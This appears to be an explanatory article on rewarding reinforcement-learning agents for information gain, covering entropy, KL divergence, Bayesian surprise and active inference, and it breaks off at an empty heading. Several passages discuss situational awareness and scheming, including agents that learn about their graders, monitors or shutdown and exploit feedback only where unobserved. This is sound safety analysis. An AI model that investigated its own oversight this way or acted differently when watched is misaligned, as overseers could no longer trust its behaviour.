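# Information Gain as a Reward: Do Agents Trained to Reduce Uncertainty Investigate Their Own Situation?

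## What it means to reward an agent for learning

Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. Statisticians use it to choose experiments, neuroscientists use it to model curiosity in animals, and AI researchers use it to train programs that explore. These programs earn a reward for learning something, whether or not it helps them with a task. Names for this reward include expected information gain, Bayesian surprise and, in a theory of the brain called active inference, epistemic value.

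AI safety researchers have reason to study such rewards because an agent that has learned to seek information might seek it about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, how graders score its answers, or when its operators plan to switch it off. A system would need this kind of information to deceive its developers.

### Agents and their rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop between an *agent* and its *environment*. At each step the agent takes in an observation, updates an internal state and passes that state to its *policy*, the rule that turns states into actions. A *reward function* scores the step with a number. Where the policy is a neural network, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely in similar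 circumstances. Many tasks come in *episodes*, stretches with a definite end such as one game or one conversation, after which the environment starts afresh. The algorithm searches for a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes.

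The designer chooses $R$, and the simplest choice is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result of a task, such as one point for winning a game and nothing for individual moves. Outcome rewards are easy to write down but can be very hard to learn from. In a maze with twenty forks, two ways to turn at each, and a prize at the end of a single route, an agent that turns at random finds the prize about once in a million episodes ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). Until then every attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, consider sparse tasks almost impossible for an agent that explores without direction.

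To give it direction, designers add an *intrinsic reward*, which they compute from the agent's own model or experience and not from success at the task. The usual recipe, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives it, is a weighted sum,

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the *extrinsic* reward that comes with the task, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. An outcome reward is an extrinsic reward that arrives only at the end. For the intrinsic part some designers pay for states that the agent has rarely met, some for observations that it predicted badly, and some for information gain.

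The idea has roots in psychology. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which monkeys took actions that led to novel pictures and people chose options that revealed unfamiliar facts, even though their choices didn't affect how much food or money they received. In older studies, rats passed up food to explore a new enclosure.

In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) trained agents to answer questions about images, such as whether the person in a photograph wore a hat. They had in mind the game of Twenty Questions, where a good question splits the remaining candidates. The agents saw each image only through small peeks, for example a block of four by four pixels. They earned one reward for the task and another for each peek, equal to the amount by which it improved their prediction of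 the entire image. The second reward did not depend on the question they had to answer, yet adding it could improve performance at the task.

An added reward can also teach an agent unintended behavior. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly and never try to win. Similarly, a designer who rewards an agent for gaining information hopes the information will help with the task, but the weighted sum does not guarantee that.

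### Measuring what an agent does not know

Paying for a reduction in uncertainty requires a measure of uncertainty. The standard approach treats a *belief* as a probability distribution over the possibilities. The *prior* is the distribution before an observation and the *posterior* is the distribution after it. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}$$

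Suppose a robot is looking for a key in one of two rooms and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Its detector, which points to the correct room 90% of the time, points left. The posterior probability that the key is in the left room is $(0.9 \times 0.5)/(0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5)$, which is 0.9.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

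When the logarithm is base 2, entropy is measured in *bits*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The detector's reading therefore reduced the robot's uncertainty about the key from 1 bit to 0.469, a gain of 0.531 bits.

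A related measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* or KL divergence, captures how far a belief has moved. It takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each possibility, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the new probabilities as weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = \sum_x \text{posterior}(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\text{posterior}(x)}{\text{prior}(x)}$$

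The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the robot it is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, again 0.531 bits. The two measures agree here because the prior was even, but they can differ. Suppose the robot takes a second reading and the detector now points right. Bayes' rule returns the belief to 0.5 for each room. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits because the robot is less certain than before, yet the KL divergence for the same step is 0.737 bits because the belief has changed considerably. (The figures 0.531 and 0.737 also show that the divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.) The second reading would therefore give a negative reward to an agent rewarded for reducing entropy and a positive reward to one rewarded for changing its belief.

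Two rooms make for easy arithmetic. In realistic environments, Murphy notes, computing the exact belief is hopelessly expensive, and working systems rely on approximations.

### Reward, behaviour and drive

People who describe agents as "curious" often conflate three things. The *reward* is a number that the training code computes. The *behaviour* is what the agent does under training with that number. A *drive* is the trained policy's tendency to seek something even when no reward is available. For example, suppose a household robot earns points for reducing its uncertainty about where things are. The points are the reward, and opening drawers is the behaviour. After training, the owner switches the points off and asks for the glass of water on the table. The robot has a drive if it opens every drawer on the way, whereas if it goes straight to the glass, it has learned to search when a search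 is needed.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training an agent on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. Instead, reward reinforces the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the presses strengthen the computations for spotting and carrying trash, but they need not make the robot interested in the button. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals whose aim is reproductive fitness. Turner grants that agents may come to value reward in a weaker, secondary way, and restricts the argument to one family of algorithms, in which reward adjusts the policy but plays no direct part in its decisions. The argument therefore does not cover an agent that calculates its expected information gain before every move, because that quantity directly affects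 each decision. A programmer can stop such an agent from seeking information for its own sake by deleting the information gain term from the calculation.

Agents trained on simple video games have acquired drives for things that were never rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put agents in a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. Like the keys, information comes before success, and it does so in so many tasks that a policy could acquire a drive for it from outcome rewards alone.

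How widely such a drive generalizes depends on what training included. In CoinRun, a second game from the same paper, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during ordinary training, so an agent that had learned to seek coins would behave the same as one that had learned to run right. The trained agents ran right and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere. When the coin's position varied in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level would collect them anywhere.

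### Situational awareness and scheming

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) counts a model as situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes knowledge of which behaviour the model's supervisors are looking for, and treats situational awareness as a skill that behavioural tests can measure, distinct from awareness in the philosophical sense.

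*Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word *scheming* broadly, for the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or deployers intend. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses it more narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Such an AI needs situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the current episode, and the belief that scoring well now will serve those goals.

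Rewarding an agent for gaining information could help it develop situational awareness. An agent cannot plan around a test or a monitor that it doesn't know exists. Ngo and colleagues warn that a policy with this knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Carlsmith divides the relevant knowledge into general information about the world, including how laboratories train models, and "self-locating" information about which model this is, who is training it, and on what reward signal. A language model absorbs much of the general information from its training text. Text written before the model existed is a poorer source of self-locating information, but an agent in the habit of looking around might find it in file names, logs or the wording of its instructions.

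The connection between rewarding information gain and scheming is looser than it may sound. Models can learn about their own situation without a special reward, and *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models already distinguish evaluation from ordinary use and adjust their answers. A schemer may also need less of this knowledge than expected. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide to score well without knowing who it is or what the date is, and wait to learn more. Nor does such knowledge give an agent a hostile goal. A reward for information matters here only to the extent that it gives the agent facts, or a habit of looking for them, that it would otherwise lack.

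### Two answers

The question is whether rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty leads to *situational information gathering*, which means acting to learn facts about its own training, testing, grading, oversight or shutdown. One answer is that the reward makes the agent investigate everything, including itself. Another is that the agent learns only the kinds of inquiry that are rewarded, so an agent rewarded for finding keys learns only to find keys.

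Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that varied training should favour general motivations, because a patchwork of narrow ones does badly whenever training brings up a situation for which the agent has no habit. This supports the idea of an all-purpose investigator. An agent rewarded for resolving uncertainty about mazes, diseases and faulty software might then investigate its own grader too. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a patchwork could be enough.

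Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the narrower result. Where training penalises even small losses of reward, a model trained to help scientists is unlikely to develop a general "curiosity drive", because following its curiosity would sometimes mean helping less. Similarly, an agent that studies its grader has fewer steps left to investigate the unknown it is rewarded for resolving. How much this matters depends on what the reward covers. The belief of the robot with the detector covered only two rooms, so learning that someone was filming the robot would have changed neither the entropy of that belief nor its KL divergence from the prior, and would have earned no reward. If the designer had rewarded certainty about the whole building, including the cameras and off-switch, the same discovery would have earned a reward.

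Many agents will fall between these cases, because their training never separated seeking information in general from seeking the particular kinds that were rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so only the new maze revealed which one the policy was following. Similarly, if an agent is rewarded for information on a thousand tasks, none of which contained a discoverable fact about the test itself, we can't tell from its training whether it would look for such a fact.

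## Expected information gain and Bayesian surprise

An agent can calculate how much it learned from an observation after making it, but to choose an action, it needs to estimate the gain in advance. The standard estimate is the action's *expected information gain*, which is the average gain across all possible observations, weighted by how probable the agent considers each one.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain in 1956. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he wanted to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. Someone who has to approve or reject a drug can rank experiments by the serious mistakes they would prevent, but a scientist who only wants to know how strong the drug is needs a different measure. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes expected information gain as the most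 common objective in the field, with applications in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering.

### Three equal forms

Write $\theta$ for the unknown, $a$ for the action and $x$ for the observation that follows. Lindley's measure is the entropy of the agent's belief now, minus the entropy it expects to have afterwards:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid a)}\big[H[p(\theta\mid x,a)]\big]$$

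Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, set two equal expressions beside it. One is the expected KL divergence from prior to posterior:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid a)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\theta\mid x,a)\,\|\,p(\theta))\big]$$

The other is the *mutual information* between the unknown and the observation, a measure of how much two quantities reveal about each other:

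$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = I(\theta;x\mid a) = \sum_{\theta,x} p(\theta,x\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta,x\mid a)}{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid a)}$$

The three forms agree because each is the average, over all pairs of $\theta$ and $x$, of $\log_2 \frac{p(\theta\mid x,a)}{p(\theta)}$, which measures how far an observation raised or lowered the probability of one value of $\theta$. Averaging over $\theta$ for each observation gives that observation's KL divergence, and averaging these divergences over observations gives the second form. Bayes' rule turns the ratio inside the logarithm into the one in the third form. Splitting the logarithm into a difference gives the first form, because the average of $\log_2 p(\theta\mid x,a)$ is minus the expected posterior entropy and the average of $-\log_2 p(\theta)$ is the prior entropy.

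The last step works because the posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it, average to the prior. If an agent expected its belief in a hypothesis to rise on average, it should already have raised that belief.

Mutual information is symmetric, so expected information gain also equals the entropy of the observation minus the entropy it would still have if the agent knew $\theta$. A screen of random static scores zero, because knowing $\theta$ would not make the static easier to predict. Mutual information is never negative, so an agent that updates by Bayes' rule never expects to end up less certain than it began.

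### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A toss is as informative about the bias as the robot's detector was about which room held the key. If the first toss lands heads, the agent's belief that the coin favors heads rises to 0.9, and the expected information gain from the first toss is again 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Starting from the observation instead gives the same answer, because the toss has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 would remain if the agent knew the bias.

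If the first toss is a head, the agent gives another head a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A toss with that probability has an entropy of 0.680 bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves an expected information gain of 0.211 bits. The second toss is expected to give less than half as much information as the first because the agent is already fairly sure which coin it has.

The figure of 0.211 bits is an expectation, and neither result of the second toss delivers it:

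| Second toss | Probability | Belief in the heads-heavy coin | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the previous belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Tail | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A tail cancels the first toss, just as the detector's second reading cancelled its first. A head makes the agent more certain but changes its beliefs only slightly. The two measures of *realised* gain differ for both results and are equal only on average, and only when the divergence is taken in the right direction. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (2014) calculates the average for both directions. The reversed average is a different quantity, which for the first toss of this coin is 0.737 bits instead of 0.531.

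Evidence can reasonably make someone less certain. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) gives the example of seeing an engine in flames, which raises the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome to its maximum of 1 bit. Someone who had felt sure of the outcome has learned something important, even though they are now unsure.

Lindley did not base the measure on decision theory, but according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo supplied that basis in 1979. Abdulsamad and colleagues explain it using a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth. The forecaster scores best, on average, by reporting an honest belief, and expected information gain is the expected improvement in score from an observation. Before the first toss, a 50/50 forecast scores −1. After it, the forecaster assigns the true bias a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1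 otherwise, for an average score of −0.469.

These sums can be computed exactly because the coin has only two possible biases and two faces. When there are many possible observations, a program has to simulate them and estimate the probability of each, which is itself an average over $\theta$. Rainforth and colleagues report that the basic method, which nests one simulation inside another, converges slowly for most problems. Using eight times as much computation divides the mean squared error by about four, whereas in an ordinary simulation it would divide the error by eight. Newer methods reduce this problem.

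### Surprise as a change of belief

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined the Bayesian surprise of an observation as the KL divergence from an observer's prior to the posterior, taken over all the models of the world the observer considers. They proposed a unit, the "wow", for a twofold change in a model's probability, which makes it the same size as a bit. Expected information gain is the average Bayesian surprise that an agent anticipates. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, note that this average is called epistemic value in active inference.

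Surprise in this sense depends on the observer. A head on the second toss carries 0.096 bits of surprise for the agent above, which has already seen a head, but 0.737 bits for an agent whose first toss was a tail. Surprise also differs from rarity. If the coin lands on its edge, and the two kinds of coin are equally likely to do that, the event is rare but the agent's belief about the bias doesn't change, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi point out more generally that outliers that are improbable under every hypothesis don't help an observer choose among the hypotheses.

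"Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention" reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of eight people watching clips of street scenes, television and video games, 50 clips in all. A program calculated the surprise at each place on the screen, using simple models of features such as colour, orientation and motion. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places more surprising than the average. The figure was 84% where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. Surprise predicted gaze better than the five other measures tested, which included motion and local contrast. Because the program modelled patches of the image and not the viewers' beliefs, the result is better evidence that eye-catching events draw people's gaze than that people look where they expect to learn most about the things they care about.

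### Paying for realised gain

A designer who rewards the agent after each observation has to pick one of the two realised measures. If the reward is the fall in entropy, the agent receives 0.531 bits for a first head and loses the same amount if a tail follows, for a total of zero. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* that such rewards add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, whatever happens in between. If the reward is Bayesian surprise, the agent receives 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits for the same two observations, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty it started with, even though its belief is back where it began.

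Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, showed the same effect over a longer run. Their learner drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes and had to recover the probabilities. The sum of its one-step surprises rose steadily, while the divergence between its current belief and its original prior rose and fell. They conclude that realised information gains don't add up the way ordinary rewards do. Expected gains do add up, so an agent can use them to plan.

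If the agent's model is right, the choice between the two rewards matters less than the example suggests. Over many episodes in which the coin really is heads-heavy half the time, two tosses earn an average of 0.742 bits under either reward. A training algorithm that maximises average reward would therefore favour the same policies under both.

When the agent's model is wrong, total Bayesian surprise can exceed the total fall in entropy. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.1 as possible chances of heads. Each time the counts of heads and tails are equal, its belief returns to 50/50, and the next toss produces 0.531 bits of Bayesian surprise whichever way it lands. A fair coin's counts keep returning to equality, so the total surprise grows without limit. An agent rewarded for surprise could therefore toss this coin forever, while one rewarded for the fall in entropy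 can never accumulate more than 1 bit.

The entropy reward has its own weakness, because an agent can become more certain of a wrong answer. When the heads-heavy coin lands tails on the first toss, which happens one time in ten, the agent earns 0.531 bits for moving towards the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues met this problem with language models that search for documents before they answer a question. A misleading document can make a model surer of a wrong answer, and an entropy reward would reinforce that. They therefore used the change in the probability of the known correct answer as the training reward.

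### Gain about what, and under which model

The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever the designer wants the agent to find out. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) allows it to be a real-world quantity, the parameters of a model, or future predictions. Rainforth and colleagues add the highest point of a function and the output of an algorithm. They also describe nuisance parameters, which a model needs to make predictions but which nobody is trying to learn. An agent should still update its beliefs about these, since they affect what it can infer from later data, but it gets no reward for learning them.

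The designer's choice of unknown therefore determines which observations earn a reward, which is why the robot looking for a key could earn nothing by noticing that someone was filming it. Observing a fact outside the unknown can still earn a reward if the fact is a clue to the unknown. Suppose a lamp beside the coin shows whether the experimenter is recording the session, and the experimenter records nine in ten sessions with the heads-heavy coin and one in ten with the other. Looking at the lamp then gives 0.531 bits, the same as a first toss. If the designer made the recording itself part of the unknown, the same look would give a full bit.

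An agent rewarded for information can thus have a reason to learn about its observers, because facts about them may be part of the unknown or a clue to it. Many designers choose a very broad unknown. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes earlier agents that measured surprise by how far new data shifted their beliefs about the weights of a neural network. When that network predicts everything the agent sees, the agent can earn a reward for learning many regularities in its surroundings, including ones the designer did not have in mind.

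An agent's model also limits what it can learn. An agent whose model doesn't include the lamp gains no information by looking at it. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, so the agent with the fair coin will never discover that the coin is fair. Sun and colleagues give a more abstract case. If an agent's predictions depend on a number only through its sign, the agent can learn the sign but nothing else about the number.

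Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that a wrong model can also lead an agent to choose poor actions. The model supplies both the probabilities of the observations and the conclusions the agent would draw from them, so an experiment can look highly informative and then teach the agent little. They treat the choice as a game against an opponent who may distort the model up to a fixed limit. The agent picks the experiment that is most informative under the worst distortion, and it updates more cautiously by raising the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a first head moves the belief in the heads-heavy coin to 0.75 instead of 0.9. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary expected information gain, and as it approaches 0, no experiment appears informative. The experimenter has to set $\alpha$ beforehand, based on how much they trust the model.

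### Planning for information

In the traditional form of adaptive design, as Rainforth and colleagues describe it, a statistician picks the experiment with the highest expected gain for the next step, runs it, updates the belief and repeats. This can be short-sighted when an action also changes what the agent can observe later. Suppose the agent has tossed a coin twice and seen two heads, so a third toss is worth only 0.030 bits, and a fresh coin of the same kind lies in the next room. Walking there teaches the agent nothing, so an agent that looks one step ahead stays and tosses the old coin. With two actions left, staying is worth at most 0.06 bits in total, while walking and then tossing the new coin is worth 0.531 bits.

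Sun and colleagues gave an early general treatment of this problem for agents. (They trace the combination of information gain with reinforcement learning to work by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1995.) They define a *curiosity Q-value*, the information that an agent expects to gain in total if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$q_\tau(h,a) = g(a\mid h) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a'} q_{\tau-1}(hax,a')\Big]$$

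Here $h$ is the history so far, $hax$ is that history extended by the action and its observation, $\tau$ is the number of actions left, and $g$ is the expected information gain of the next action alone. With one action left, the second term disappears. An agent using this formula can take a step that teaches it nothing in order to learn more later, as with the walk to the next room.

Exact planning of this kind soon requires too much computation. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a plan of twenty steps has about a trillion branches. If planning has no end date, the total expected gain can also be infinite. Tossing the coin with two possible biases can yield at most 1 bit, but if the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the expected gain from $T$ tosses keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of $T$. Sun and colleagues therefore discount later gains. They also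 propose a shortcut in which the agent plans at each step as if its current beliefs will stay fixed, takes the first action of that plan, and then updates its beliefs. They proved that in a finite environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other, the values from this shortcut converge on the exact ones as evidence accumulates.

They tested the shortcut in a simulated world of 60 states. A corridor of 50 states, where every move worked reliably, connected two clusters of five states, where moves had random results. The agent had 4,000 steps to learn how the world responded to its actions. In a typical run, an agent that moved at random had trouble getting through the corridor. An agent that maximised expected gain one step ahead crossed back and forth, presumably because untried moves in the corridor offered some gain. The planner also crossed, and learned clearly more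 than the others, especially early on.

A fourth agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and its reward was the realised gain from each step. It got stuck in the cluster where it started. After a few attempts, the first step into the corridor had become completely predictable and gave almost no reward, while moves inside the cluster still gave a little. The agent therefore valued the corridor less than the cluster and stayed away from the other end, where it had the most left to learn.

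## Epistemic value in active inference

Most designers who want a curious agent add information gain to a task reward and choose how much weight to give it. Active inference combines goals and information gain in a single quantity called *expected free energy*. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed active inference as a theory of how brains perceive and act, and engineers also use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden facts about the world produce its observations. It uses the model to update its beliefs and predict where each available plan would lead, then picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

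### Pragmatic and epistemic value

In active inference, a "policy" usually means a plan, that is, a fixed sequence of actions. Goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, so an agent that wants food gives food a high probability. Millidge and colleagues split the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$, at one future step, into two parts:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(x\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\pi))\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

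Here $o$ is a future observation and $x$ is the hidden state behind it. $Q(o\mid\pi)$ and $Q(x\mid\pi)$ are the agent's predictions of each if it follows plan $\pi$, $Q(x\mid o,\pi)$ is the belief it would hold after seeing $o$, and $\tilde p(o)$ is the distribution that encodes its goals. *Pragmatic value* is the expected log preference. *Epistemic value* is the expected information gain about the hidden state, which equals the mutual information between state and observation. Both terms have a minus sign because the agent minimises $G$. For a longer plan, the agent sums $G$ over the steps.

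The formula has no weight $\beta$, but the goal distribution $\tilde p$ similarly affects how much information counts relative to goals. With base-2 logarithms, both values are in bits, and doubling an observation's probability under $\tilde p$ makes it worth one more bit. Information therefore counts for less in an agent with sharp preferences. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten et al., 2025) points out that an agent only pursues its goals if the epistemic part is removed, and is doing Lindley's experimental design if it has no goals.

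### Salience and novelty

A hidden state is a fact about the current situation, such as where the agent is or what lies behind a door. An agent may also be unsure about the *parameters* of its model, which describe how the world works in general, such as how often doors are locked. Many versions of expected free energy include a second term for information gain about these parameters. In active inference, *salience* is the expected information gain about hidden states, and *novelty* is the expected information gain about parameters.

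Novelty in active inference depends on how much an agent can still learn about how its environment works, not on how often it has visited a place. Suppose an agent enters a new corridor that works exactly like the hundred it already knows. An ordinary novelty bonus would be high because the agent has never been there, but novelty in active inference would be zero because the agent has no rule left to learn. A slot machine that the agent has played fifty times could still offer novelty if the agent remains unsure how often the machine pays out.

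Salience and novelty can favour different actions. An agent learns most about its current situation from observations it already knows how to interpret, but to learn how the world works, it has to try things whose results it can't yet predict.

### A T-maze with a cue

The standard illustration is a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts at the junction. One arm, equally likely to be the left or the right, gives food 90% of the time and a mild shock 10% of the time, and the other has the reverse odds. Once the rat enters an arm, it can't leave. A cue at the foot of the T shows without error which arm is better.

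Suppose the rat's goal distribution makes food four times as probable as getting nothing, and getting nothing four times as probable as a shock. Relative to getting nothing, food is then worth 2 bits and a shock is worth −2 bits. The rat plans one move at a time.

| Situation and move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: stay at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
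| Start: enter either arm | 0 | 0.531 | −0.531 |
| Start: go to the cue | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cue shows left: enter the left arm | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Cue shows left: enter the right arm | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Cue shows left: stay at the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, food and shock are equally likely in either arm, so their values cancel. By entering an arm, the rat would learn as much about which arm is good as the robot learned about the key from its detector, but the cue would show it for certain. The rat therefore goes to the cue first. It then has nothing left to learn about the maze and goes to the food for its pragmatic value alone.

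If the rat begins 90% sure that the left arm is good, it skips the cue, because the left arm offers 1.28 bits of pragmatic value and 0.211 bits of information, while the cue offers only 0.469 bits of information. A rat with the same beliefs but much weaker preferences would still check the cue first. The rat's choice changes when food is worth about 0.4 bits more than nothing and a shock 0.4 bits less.

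Some agents choose at random, with probabilities that favour low expected free energy. If each move's probability is proportional to $2^{-G}$, the rat in the table goes to the cue first only 34% of the time. Designers can multiply $G$ by a *precision* parameter to make the choice less random.

Going to the cue does not prove that an agent values information for its own sake. A rat that planned two moves ahead, and accounted for what it would learn from the cue, would go there just to get the food. It would expect 1.6 bits of pragmatic value from visiting the cue and then the correct arm, and none from picking an arm blindly.

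### Does curiosity follow from first principles?

Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, describe exploration in active inference as a consequence of the theory's structure that doesn't have to be added separately. The argument starts from Friston's *free energy principle*, according to which any system that continues to exist acts as though it were avoiding improbable observations. The improbability of an observation, $-\log p(o)$, is its *surprisal*, which differs from its Bayesian surprise. Surprisal is usually too hard to compute, so the agent minimises *variational free energy*, which is never smaller than surprisal and equals it when the agent's approximate beliefs match the exact posterior. An agent that always minimises free energy, the argument goes, must choose plans that will keep free energy low in the future. Since the agent doesn't know what it will observe, it averages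 over possible observations, and the result is supposed to be expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley reject the last step. Carrying variational free energy forward in time, they argue, gives a different quantity, which they call the *free energy of the future*:

$$\mathrm{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(x\mid o) - \log \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{EFE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(x\mid \pi) - \log \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

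The free energy of the future contains the belief after the observation, while expected free energy (EFE) contains the belief before it. EFE therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is present "by construction".

In the T-maze, adding the information gain back gives every first move a score of zero, so the rat has no reason to visit the cue. Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. This depends on how the model represents the agent's goals. If it represents them through the probability of an observation given a state, the agent is penalised for gaining information. If it represents them as a distribution over observations alone, as in the T-maze, and the beliefs are exact, the agent is indifferent to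 information.

The free energy of the future is an upper bound on the agent's expected surprisal, measured against its goals, so reducing it limits that surprisal. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, and an agent can reduce it by learning more without making the observations it wants any more likely, as the rat does when it visits the cue.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This produces the same epistemic value, plus an extra reward for observations that stay unpredictable even when the state is known. The extra reward is a drawback in the T-maze, where entering an arm at the start now earns 0.531 bits for information and 0.469 bits for pure chance, a total equal to the reward for going to the cue.

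Millidge was later more critical, arguing in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) that the existing derivations were either incorrect or largely assumed their conclusion, and that in practice the theory had no particular advantage over adding an exploration bonus where one is needed.

In 2025, De Vries and colleagues gave a new derivation of expected free energy by adding factors called *epistemic priors* to the agent's model. One favours plans that could lead to many different states, another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations that would change beliefs about the parameters. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model means minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for complexity. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the result to models with three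 groups of parameters.

The theorem lets an agent use one procedure for both perception and planning. The preference for information comes from the added priors, which de Vries and colleagues chose so that the result would follow. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent would be curious without them. The priors are also unusual because, as *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) notes, they depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute, so it has to solve for both together.

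Another defence comes from physics. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to a version of the free energy principle that covers whole paths through time. Millidge and colleagues had already objected to an earlier physical argument, which derived expected free energy from a system's long-run steady state. They argued that it only moved the question to why an agent should minimise the physical quantity the derivation started from.

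It is disputed whether every system that keeps itself going must be curious, and the support for that claim is weak. An agent whose program calculates expected free energy will seek information whether or not the claim is true.

### An agent that stopped exploring

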